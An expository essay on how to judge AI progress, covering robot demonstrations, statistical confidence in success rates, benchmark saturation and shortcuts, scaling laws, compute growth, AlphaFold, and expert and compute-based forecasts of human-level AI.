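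Even an honest, unaided demonstration can be a long way from a product. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2012, and in 2026 Waymo's fleet in San Francisco was still tiny compared with the number of cars in the city. He attributes such delays partly to a "long tail" of rare events, such as tumbleweed or a sheet of polystyrene blowing across the road, which engineers take decades to find and handle. A demonstration need not include any of these events. Brooks uses the phrase "humanoid theater" for films of household robots on sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. He considers a demonstration solid when it works repeatedly.

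### What a success rate leaves open

Even when a team reports every attempt, the percentage can mislead. Suppose a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 attempts, or 90%. Its true success rate, the share it would reach over a large number of attempts under the same conditions, may be higher or lower. In a post about testing robots in simulation, NVIDIA gives a 95% confidence interval of 80.5% to 95.9% for this result. A robot with a true rate of 80.5% would succeed 63 or more times in 70 only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 95.9% would succeed 63 or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. With 1,030 attempts and the same 90% score, the interval narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%. Many videos show only one successful attempt, for which the same method gives an interval of 2.5% to 100%.

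These differences matter because most jobs consist of many grasps. If grasps are independent, a robot that succeeds at 96% of them has about a 44% chance (0.96^20) of completing 20 in a row. For the robot with 63 successes in 70, the two ends of the interval give chances of about 1% and 43%. A warehouse robot making 300 picks an hour at 96% would fail about 12 times an hour. To fail only once in an eight-hour shift, it would need a success rate of 99.96%.

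A confidence interval also accounts only for chance. It applies to future attempts only if they resemble past ones, and outside the laboratory they often don't. *Reliability*, the share of attempts that succeed without human help under ordinary working conditions, can therefore be well below the measured rate. In Kalashnikov and colleagues' bin-emptying test of QT-Opt, for example, a robot had 30 attempts to remove 28 objects. At a steady 96% success rate, it would have emptied the bin about 88% of the time, but it did so in only two of five trials. The objects differed from those in the main test, and the robot tended to remove the easy ones first.

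### How far a video should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Call the possibility that general superhuman AI is near "fast", and the possibility that it is far off "slow". For someone who has just seen an impressive robot video, the rule is:

P(fast given video) = P(video given fast) × P(fast) ÷ [P(video given fast) × P(fast) + P(video given slow) × P(slow)]

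Suppose this person started out 20% confident in "fast". They think such a video would have a 0.9 chance of appearing if "fast" is true and a 0.6 chance if "slow" is true, since companies make impressive videos either way. Their confidence in "fast" would then rise to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. If the video had only a 0.1 chance of appearing in a slow world, their confidence would rise to 69%. So the strength of the evidence depends on how surprising the video would be if AI were progressing slowly, and a viewer's amazement is a poor measure of that.

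More videos add less evidence than one might expect. A second video with the same probabilities would raise the 27% to 36%, but only if it were independent of the first. Robot companies compete for the same investors, and The Star reports that one of them, Figure AI, had raised almost $2 billion since 2022. These companies have good reason to release videos in a slow world too, and once one does, the others are likely to follow. With these numbers, seeing no such video would be stronger evidence than seeing one, because it would cut the original 20% to about 6%.

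### What a demonstration does establish

One success refutes a claim that something is impossible. OpenAI's robot hand solved a fully scrambled Rubik's Cube in only two of ten trials, but those two showed that a policy trained entirely in simulation could do it.

Experts have often been wrong about what a method could never do. Brooks acknowledged in his 2015 essay that many researchers had been sure that backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each number in a neural network, had no future. It now underlies nearly all modern AI. The Navy's expectations for the perceptron were absurd for 1958, but the machine was an early step towards the networks that now generate speech and text. It would have been hard to tell at the time, from a demonstration alone, whether the perceptron was such a step or a case like Dreyfus's monkey.

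It is easier to judge whether a method is general when it succeeds at several different tasks. A trick that suits one game should fail at the next, so each further success is evidence of generality. Mitchell's reviewer argues that DeepMind could move quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, a program that also plays Atari video games, because techniques for one search problem carry over to others. The reviewer also puts GPT-3 at perhaps 1% of general intelligence and chess at 0.001%, which makes GPT-3 closer to general intelligence than to chess when counted in factors of ten. The reviewer admits that these percentages are guesses, but uses them to make the reasonable point that breadth comes in degrees. The reviewer still accepts that the first-step fallacy is real. Researchers tend to fit their methods to the tasks they publish on, which makes an advance look more general than it is.

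A demonstration is also stronger evidence when performance improves predictably with data or computing power, because researchers can then estimate what a larger system will do before building it. But such trends can end abruptly. Brooks's 2017 essay gives the example of the iPod, whose storage at a price of $400 rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Doubling every year for another ten years would have brought it to 160,000 gigabytes, but the iPhone with the most storage in 2017 had 256. Few people needed room for more music, so there was little reason to keep adding storage at that rate.

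### The opposite mistake

Wariness of hype can also lead to errors. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, argued that researchers who study language systems had begun to describe them as much weaker than they were. He traced part of the problem to old results. In 2017 Jia and Liang altered the passages in a reading test in ways that did not fool people, and the score of the best program they studied fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Mitchell cites one of those papers, by Tal Linzen, among others to support her claim that programs pass language benchmarks by using shortcuts. Her claim may still be right, but some of the evidence for it was out of date.

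Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, which Google had released in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a 2020 model that researchers could have tested with almost the same code, scored 96%. Bowman explains that good analysis takes time and that researchers often have reason to study older models, on which they can reproduce effects already observed.

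Some tests exaggerate failure, just as a selected take exaggerates success. Researchers build *adversarial* test sets by collecting questions that a particular model gets wrong, so that model scores zero on them however good it is. A careful person might also score zero if the questions were chosen because that person disagreed with the majority on them. Bowman therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to say which model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether the testers had set out to trick it.

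Brooks does not meet this standard when he writes in *Three Laws* that language models "cannot reason at all", since he names no model and no test. He bases the claim on how the models work, which is by predicting likely next words. Bowman discusses a similar argument, by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument under some definitions of "meaning", but notes that no prediction follows from it about how well the system will do tasks that consist entirely of text.

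Bowman criticises hype, including a 2018 claim that machine translation had reached human level, but he worries that dismissing real progress also does harm. A company that can see that its system works will stop listening to researchers who call it useless, even when they are right that it is biased. Society may also prepare too late for more capable systems.

### Questions to ask, applied to QT-Opt

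An informative demonstration comes with answers to questions like the following. Kalashnikov and colleagues published enough detail about QT-Opt to answer most of them.

- *How many attempts did the team make, and did it count them all?* The 96% covers all 714 attempts. The 95% interval runs from roughly 94% to 97%, so luck explains little of the result.

- *Had the system met these objects and surroundings before?* The test objects were new to it, and many were awkward. They included see-through and reflective things, and a soft toy octopus that often slipped out after the robot had lifted it by a tentacle. The bin and the type of arm were the same as in training. The test therefore measured *generalization*, success on things that were not in the training data, for objects but not for places.

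- *What help did it have?* The robots chose their own movements, but the team had set hard limits on where the gripper could go, to prevent collisions. Some objects rolled into corners beyond those limits, where no policy could have picked them up.

- *How well does an older or simpler method do?* Google's previous system scored 78% in the main test. On the block puzzle, QT-Opt succeeded in 19 of 24 attempts and the older system in 13. The difference on the puzzle is small enough to be chance.

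- *Does performance improve predictably?* With stored data alone, success rose from 78% after 320,000 attempts to 87% after 580,000. This is encouraging, but two points cannot show whether the gains were about to shrink.

- *Does the same method work on other tasks?* The team described its method as applicable to other handling skills but tested it only on grasping. It is a form of Q-learning, which DeepMind had already used to train programs for Atari games, so the general approach had some record elsewhere.

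- *Would the result have been likely even if general superhuman AI were far off?* Almost certainly. A well-funded team had spent months on one skill, using a method that already worked on other problems. The result is strong evidence that robots can learn to pick up unfamiliar objects from a bin, and should hardly change anyone's estimate of when AI will surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

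## What the broader measures of progress showed by 2021

People who thought in 2021 that AI was improving quickly could cite scores on the same test over several years, as well as single results such as QT-Opt's. They could also cite measurements of the computing power and algorithms behind those scores. Most of these numbers had improved fast, although some tests measured less than their names suggested.

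### How long a benchmark lasted

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared how long programs took to reach human level on three benchmarks. They took 15 years on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and nine months on GLUE, a set of short English-language tasks from 2018.

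Researchers often count an answer on ImageNet as correct if the right label is among the program's five best guesses. By this measure, AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, scored 79.1% when Hernandez and Brown retrained it. They used an accuracy level of 92.9% for ResNet-50, a 2015 design. In March 2021, the AI Index (2021), a yearly report from Stanford, noted that scores were starting to flatten on some of the largest vision benchmarks and that the field needed harder ones.

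Language tests saturated faster. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that GLUE's creators thought solving it was beyond the methods of the time, but it saturated within a year. A harder replacement, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives SuperGLUE scores of 69.0 out of 100 for a large version of the 2018 model BERT and 89.0 for the best system of May 2020. By March 2021, the AI Index reported that systems had reached human level.

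These shrinking lifetimes suggest progress was speeding up, but the tests were not equally hard. Programs improving at the same pace will match people sooner on a benchmark where they start 10 points behind than on one where they start 40 points behind. Kiela and colleagues charted several popular benchmarks together by setting the first score on each to minus one and the human score to zero. This makes it easy to compare how long each gap took to close, but hides how wide each gap was at the start.

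### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) allow a cleaner comparison, because GPT-3 is mainly a larger version of nearly the same design. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of an expert workshop on GPT-3, puts the training text at 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 and 570 for GPT-3.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets without training it on any of the tasks. In *zero-shot* tests the model received only an instruction. In *few-shot* tests it also received typically 10 to 100 solved examples. The scores below are all zero-shot. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

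| Measure | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers in the network | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text (lower is better) | 35.8 | 20.5 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage (lower is better) | 8.63 | 3.00 |
| CoQA, conversational questions about a passage (out of 100) | 55 | 81.5 |
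| Natural Questions, factual questions answered from memory | 4% | 14.6% |

Models with extra training on thousands of examples of the task still held the record on most such tests. GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task, slightly above BERT and far below the best specialized model. But a single model could now attempt translation, quizzes and word puzzles without extra training for each. This breadth was better evidence of progress toward general AI than another record on one test.

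GPT-3 also wrote short news articles, which the team mixed with real ones and showed to about 80 people. They identified which were machine-written with 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With articles from a deliberately bad model, accuracy was 86%.

On other tasks, GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could not restore words spelled backwards. A bug in the filter OpenAI used to remove test questions from the training text had left some of them in. OpenAI estimated that this made little difference on most benchmarks, and it marked or withheld the results it doubted.

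### Codex and working programs

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., July 2021) measured how often language models could write programs that worked. Its benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short problems, which the researchers wrote by hand because the models had already seen solutions to many published ones. Each problem describes a function in plain English, and a solution counts only if it passes all of the problem's tests, about eight on average. With one attempt per problem, GPT-3 solved none, GPT-J (an open model from 2021) solved 11.4%, and OpenAI's new model Codex solved 28.8%.

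The rise from 0% to 28.8% in little more than a year came from training on 159 gigabytes of public Python code, so it doesn't measure how fast AI in general was improving. Codex had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the full GPT-3. Starting from a model that had already learned English made training faster but did not improve the final result. The comparison does show that the method behind GPT-3 also worked on code when there was enough code to learn from.

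Given 100 attempts at each problem, Codex solved 70.2% of the problems at least once. If every problem had been equally hard, with a 28.8% chance of success per attempt, it would have solved practically all of them. So some problems must have been easy for Codex and others nearly impossible. It had particular trouble with descriptions of long chains of operations and with working out which operation applied to which variable. A programmer without ready-made tests would also have had to find the correct program among the hundred.

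### A jump after years of standstill

The most dramatic result of the period came from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take years. Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested their shape-prediction programs in a contest called CASP. The organisers hand out the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes nobody has published, and assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them.

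Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the assessors in 2020, explain the score in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). The assessors take one atom in each amino acid and work out what percentage of these atoms the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. A score of about 20 is little better than random, about 70 means the shape is right both overall and locally, and above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

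Overall progress largely stopped between the contests of 2002 and 2016. In 2018 leading teams used neural networks to predict the distances between parts of the chain, and the best scores on the hardest proteins rose from around 40 to over 60. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won that year, but gave the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all proteins. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest ones, where the next best prediction was below 60.

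AlphaFold 2's result was so good that one assessor wondered whether the team had cheated. Lupas and colleagues had an unusually good way to check, because for almost a decade they had been unable to work out the shape of a membrane protein from their own X-ray data. AlphaFold 2's prediction was the only one accurate enough to let them solve it readily.

AlphaFold 2 left parts of the protein folding problem unsolved, including the path by which a protein reaches its shape, how the shape changes and how the protein recognises the molecules it binds to. It also depended on decades of laboratory work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* attributes much of the progress of methods like it to the steady growth in published structures and the rapid growth in genetic sequencing, as well as to deep learning.

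A forecaster who extended the trend from 2002 to 2016 would have expected almost no progress by 2020. The scale was the same throughout and the measurements were good, but they did not show that a new method was coming.

### A formula for returns to scale

Language models seemed more predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models with between 768 and 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and looked for patterns in their *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The penalty for each piece is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct piece, and the loss is the average of these penalties. If the model gave the correct piece a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.3.

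They found that loss falls smoothly as computing power grows, provided that developers have enough text and choose a suitable size of model:

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and C₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. Training with 1 petaflop/s-day gives a loss of 310,000,000^0.050, or about 2.66, and training with 10 gives about 2.37. The tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11%, since 10^−0.050 is about 0.89. Perplexity, the number of equally likely pieces of text the model is in effect choosing among, falls from about 14 to about 11.

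Every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by another 11%. The improvement is very regular, but halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation (2^20). Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was weakening at the upper end of their data, although it has to flatten before loss reaches zero. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues then extended the trend to a hundred times more computation and found at most a slight departure from the curve.

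This gave forecasters a tested reason to expect that the next, larger model would be better, which the robot demonstrations had not done. Several participants in the workshop on GPT-3 expected the gains to continue well beyond its size. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra computation for a bigger model. With ten times the computation, they recommended about 5.4 times the model size but only 1.9 times the data. DeepMind researchers later reached a different law with their model Chinchilla, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) addresses the disagreement.

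Predicting a model's abilities from its loss is harder than predicting the loss itself. GPT-3's second-largest version could add and subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time, and it got fewer than 10% right on every other kind of arithmetic problem the team tried. The full version, 13 times as large, got all the two-digit additions right and 80% of the three-digit ones. The smooth loss curve gave no sign that arithmetic would appear between those two sizes.

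Part of this jump may come from the scoring, which gave no credit for a partly correct answer. A model that gets each of three digits right half the time, independently, gets the whole answer right one time in eight. If it gets each digit right 93% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 80% of the time. Many other abilities improved smoothly. GPT-3's scores on trivia questions rose steadily with model size, as did the share of programming problems Codex solved.

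### How fast computation grew

The formula predicts loss from computation, so a forecaster also needs to know how fast computation is growing. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI examined 15 AI systems and estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Early in 2022, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues) repeated the analysis with 123 systems going back to 1952. It found that training computation doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. For a separate group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, the doubling time was about ten months.

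Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies computation by about 200,000, doubling every six months by about 1,000, and doubling every ten months by 64. A forecaster who used the 2018 figure in 2021 would therefore have expected far larger models by 2026 than one who used the revised estimates.

Some people had concluded from the same kind of data that growth had nearly stopped. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov pointed out that GPT-3 had taken only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Sevilla and colleagues think that both this estimate and the one from 2018 mistakenly fit a single line to a few systems from two different groups. AlphaGo Zero was far above the usual trend for its time, so growth looks very fast if the data end with it and very slow if they start with it. Sevilla and colleagues are not certain of their own division into two groups. The ten-month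 figure rests on only 16 models, and the data fit anything from about eight months to 17.

Better algorithms also reduced the computation needed for a given result. Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it took to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less than AlexNet had in 2012, so the requirement halved every 16 months. At the traditional rate of Moore's law, hardware would have become only 11 times as efficient over the same period.

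The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy about two-thirds of the way through training, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Rates of improvement also varied by task. In machine translation, the computation needed for a fixed result fell 61-fold in three years. Hernandez and Brown were unsure how far any of these rates would apply elsewhere, and suspected that 44 was an underestimate because it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. Later estimates are higher. Genewein and colleagues' 2026 figure for algorithms in general is about threefold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the ImageNet result.

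Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became about 25 times as efficient. Hernandez and Brown multiplied these figures and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold, though they called this part of their paper speculative. The estimate also covers a period when companies could raise their spending from a very low level. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended the 3.4-month doubling trend into the future and concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties would make it impossible to sustain.

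### High scores for the wrong reasons

The AI100 panel's warning that language models had exploited accidental patterns in test questions applied to some of the most popular benchmarks. In a *natural language inference* test, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On some of these tests, programs could often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. If the question writers tended to put "not" in the contradictions, for example, a program could score well by looking for that word, without comparing the sentences.

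Kiela and colleagues tried to prevent this with Dynabench, a platform where people write questions that they hope a current model will get wrong, and other people check that the questions have a clear answer. When a better model appears, the writers create new questions to challenge it. Dynabench grew out of Adversarial NLI, an earlier inference test built in a similar way. Models that scored above 90% on the standard inference benchmarks scored no higher than 50% on its last two rounds, where guessing would give about 33%.

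Bowman's caution about adversarial tests applies here, since in the later rounds people fooled the model in fewer than one attempt in ten. Still, other people had confirmed the right answers, so the low scores show a weakness that the standard benchmarks had missed.

The human scores were doubtful too. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the linguist Christopher Potts remarked at a 2019 AI Index workshop that such comparisons often underestimate how well people can do. If the human score is too low, a program can beat it and be called superhuman while careful people still do better.

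In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made the more basic objection that no fixed set of questions can measure a general ability such as "language understanding", however well programs do on it. The title refers to a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but whose last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

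Researchers assembled GLUE and ImageNet haphazardly, though people treated these two benchmarks as general more often than any others. GLUE's developers asked colleagues to suggest tasks, received about 30 suggestions, and first removed those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The remaining tasks did not cover language skills systematically, and all were in English. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the photographs whose origin researchers could trace came from the United States, and only about 1% each came from China and India. Yet when Microsoft's model DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

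Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a human-level score on SuperGLUE as human-level command of language, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that language models were improving. GPT-3 beat GPT-2 on tests that different people had built for different purposes, and a flaw in one test would not explain gains on all the others.

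None of these trends came from robotics, where the record was much weaker. By 2021 companies routinely used AI for vision and language in their products, but few types of robot had left the lab. According to the AI100 panel, the robots in use outside it, such as delivery robots on some campuses, were prone to mistakes in unfamiliar places. Some robots had become agile. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas could run and do backflips, but this was only partly evidence of what learning could achieve, because its makers had combined learning with older control methods and painstaking engineering.

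### Two summaries of the same year

The AI Index and the AI100 panel both described rapid progress in language in 2021, but they stressed different things. The AI Index concluded that language technology had begun to improve faster than the tests for it. It cited how quickly SuperGLUE had followed GLUE, as well as economic effects such as Google and Microsoft building BERT into their search engines.

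The panel put more weight on what the scores did not show. It wrote that language models did not show deep understanding of the texts they processed, which limited their use in sensitive work. It said that part of the skill in using them was finding tasks where incomplete mastery was still useful. The two accounts are compatible, because a test can become too easy for the best systems without measuring the ability it is named after.

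### No common scale, and no finish line

An observer in 2021 could measure the pace of progress on many separate tests but could not combine the results into a single measure. Hernandez and Brown point out that equal gains in score can reflect very different reductions in errors. Rises from 94.99% to 99.99% and from 89% to 94% are both gains of five points, but the first cuts the number of errors 500-fold, while the second cuts it by less than half.

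The importance of an error also depends on the task. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who wrote in 2012 that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, but that telling whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat requires 99% or more. The average of such scores has no clear meaning, because the percentages measure different things even though they have the same range.

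*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) describes a later attempt to build an overall index from the many benchmarks in the database Papers With Code. In one version, the index rises each day by the average rate of improvement on the benchmarks with new best results, giving more weight to benchmarks with more entries. The index gives a single rate of progress, but that rate depends heavily on which tests researchers chose to build and work on. For example, doubling the number of image-recognition benchmarks could change the index without any change in what AI can do.

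The remaining distance to human ability was even harder to measure. The scaling law predicts a model's loss, but it doesn't show what loss would correspond to human ability. A human score on a benchmark allows a comparison only on that benchmark, and GLUE showed that passing the human score might imply little about ability beyond it. CASP was unusual because it had used the same scale for two decades and had a known target, the accuracy of a laboratory measurement. Its assessors could therefore tell how close AlphaFold 2 had come to that target, though only for predicting protein shapes.

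## How forecasters turned pace into dates, 2012 to 2021

There was no common scale for AI ability and no agreed definition of human-level AI, so anyone who wanted to forecast when it would arrive had to supply both. Robin Hanson asked experts how far their own fields had come toward human-level ability, and estimated that it would take two to four centuries. Ajeya Cotra measured the remaining progress in computation and estimated a date in the 2050s. Paul Christiano focused less on the date than on how AI would develop. He expected progress to be gradual enough for people to see transformative AI coming in trends and in the economy.

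### Asking experts how far they had come

Hanson, now an economist, worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he returned to an AI conference and wrote the blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, guessing that methods based on probability, the area he knew best, had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years. He had noticed no acceleration. Until 2017 he put the same question to other experts he met at talks and workshops, and about 15 answered. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because a field defined in hindsight tends to consist of the work that went well.

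The research group AI Impacts collected the answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which it later extended.

| Year | Expert | Subfield | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Several people at the conference | Mostly probability-based methods | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
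| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
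| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now above it | Not given |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Less than 0.5% | Not given |

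Hanson reached his estimate of two to four centuries by assuming a constant rate of progress. At that rate, a field that covers 10% of the distance in 20 years needs 200 years to cover all of it, and a field that covers 5% needs 400. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives the median more exactly, as 372 years from 2020. Mitchell's answer alone gives the same figure, since 400 years minus the 20 that had passed by 2012 and the eight from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372.

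This result depends far more on the assumption of a constant rate than on the experts' percentages. A field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years moves at a quarter of a percent a year, so the remaining 95% takes 380 years. If the rate had instead doubled every five years, the 5% would have come from four periods contributing about 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.3% and 2.7%. If the doubling continues, the next four periods add 5.3%, 10.7%, 21.3% and 42.7%, which brings the total to 85%. The rate then doubles again, and the field covers the rest within a year. The same 5% estimate therefore implies a wait of about 21 years instead of 380.

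Dollar's answer shows why this matters for grasping. He gave it in May 2014, the year before Pinto and Gupta reported their experiments with Baxter. If we take his answer as exactly 1% and assume a constant rate of progress, it implies almost 2,000 more years. If the rate doubles every five years, it implies 33. Dollar described the acceleration only as "noticeable," so we can't tell from his answer which figure is closer.

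In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a very similar question in a larger survey. The same calculation, applied to 107 of the answers, gave a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of Hanson's figure. One reason for the difference is that Hanson spoke only to people with at least 20 years in their field. The 2016 survey had just eight such respondents, and their median was 142 years. The median for the 69 respondents with less than ten years' experience was 24 years.

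AI Impacts offers two explanations for this difference. One is that most progress was recent, so newcomers had seen only the fast part, while veterans averaged it with the slow years before. The other is that newcomers overrate the advances they witnessed. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought their field was speeding up, which favours the first explanation, but people who overrate recent work would also think progress was speeding up. The surveys also covered different subfields. Nobody in the 2016 sample named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, and human-level AI may need both.

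Critics of Hanson's method also pointed to computing power. At the traditional pace of Moore's law, the computation a given sum could buy doubled every two years, so it grew about a thousandfold over the experts' 20 years. If their 5% progress depended on such growth, continuing at the same rate for another 380 years would take 190 more doublings, or roughly 10^57 times as much computation. Physics almost certainly rules that out. The argument holds only if computation limits progress, in which case human-level AI must come much sooner than Hanson calculated or not at all.

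The simplest way to test Hanson's extrapolation is to look at the same fields again. Christiano did this informally in a comment under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a post by the LessWrong user Jotto999. For analogical reasoning, he used the kind of letter puzzle that Mitchell had studied, such as what "z" becomes if "a" becomes "ab". OpenAI's then-current language model got nine out of ten right. On this one it answered "zb", but Christiano assumed "zy" was intended. He thought language processing had advanced by much more than another 20% of the distance. He found grasping hard to judge, but doubted that anyone could defend a figure below 10% for the previous decade, and guessed that robots in simulation might be roughly at human level.

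These were one critic's quick judgments, and ten published puzzles are a weak test of analogy in general. But the change in language was too large for a constant 1% a year to be believable. Hanson's survey is still useful as a record of how slow progress had felt to people who had spent decades in the field.

### From brain size to a date

Cotra's draft report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, replaced impressions of distance with an estimate of computation. She circulated it in 2020 with a note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the particular numbers were still changing. Karnofsky sets out the main version of the calculation in *Forecasting transformative AI*:

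1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs. Assume that an AI model would have to be about ten times as large, because artificial networks may be less efficient than brains.
2. Decide how long one attempt at the training task lasts. Telling a cat from a dog takes a person about a second, while writing a scientific paper takes months. Training needs a huge number of attempts, so longer ones cost much more.
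3. Use the training costs of existing models to work out what this one would cost. In 2021, with attempts lasting days to months, the answer was around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.
4. Project how fast computing will get cheaper, how fast algorithms will improve, and how much more companies will spend. Cotra allowed for training runs that cost a trillion dollars or more.
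5. Find the year in which the largest affordable training run is big enough.

Cotra did this for several "anchors". One was based on the computation that all animals in history had performed, rather than on the brain, in case training had to repeat the work of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she reserved 10% of her probability for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Combining the anchors, she estimated a chance of more than 10% that transformative AI would be possible by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

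Strictly, these are dates for when someone could afford to train such a model. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a 2022 critique, suggests adding up to four years to build the model and put it to use.

Reviewers argued most about the second step. A model that writes one good sentence after another can produce a whole essay without practising on whole essays, so a model may be able to learn a long task without practising it from start to finish. No one knew whether research could be divided up this way. Karnofsky thought Cotra had probably been too cautious here, but he also said everything could be delayed until someone found a way to let a model practise science millions of times.

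A large error in the second step changes the forecast date surprisingly little. If attempts take an hour instead of a second, training needs 3,600 times as much compute. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, six and a half years of growth would supply the extra compute.

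An error in the growth rate does much more. GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 calculations to train, and the gap to be closed was roughly a factor of 10^12. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that takes about 22 years. The retrospective gives the growth that actually followed as 10.7-fold a year, which closes the same gap in under 12. (Cotra's own model was more complicated than this and gave later dates.)

Most of this error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for ImageNet, but assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't tune their methods directly to a system that nobody has built, as they can to a benchmark. She estimated progress of about 30% a year, while the later estimate is 200%. According to the retrospective, algorithms had less room to improve on AlexNet's old task than at the frontier. Cotra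 had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

When John Crox put the newer growth rates into a descendant of the model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra had already moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, thought training on short tasks might achieve more than she had assumed, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

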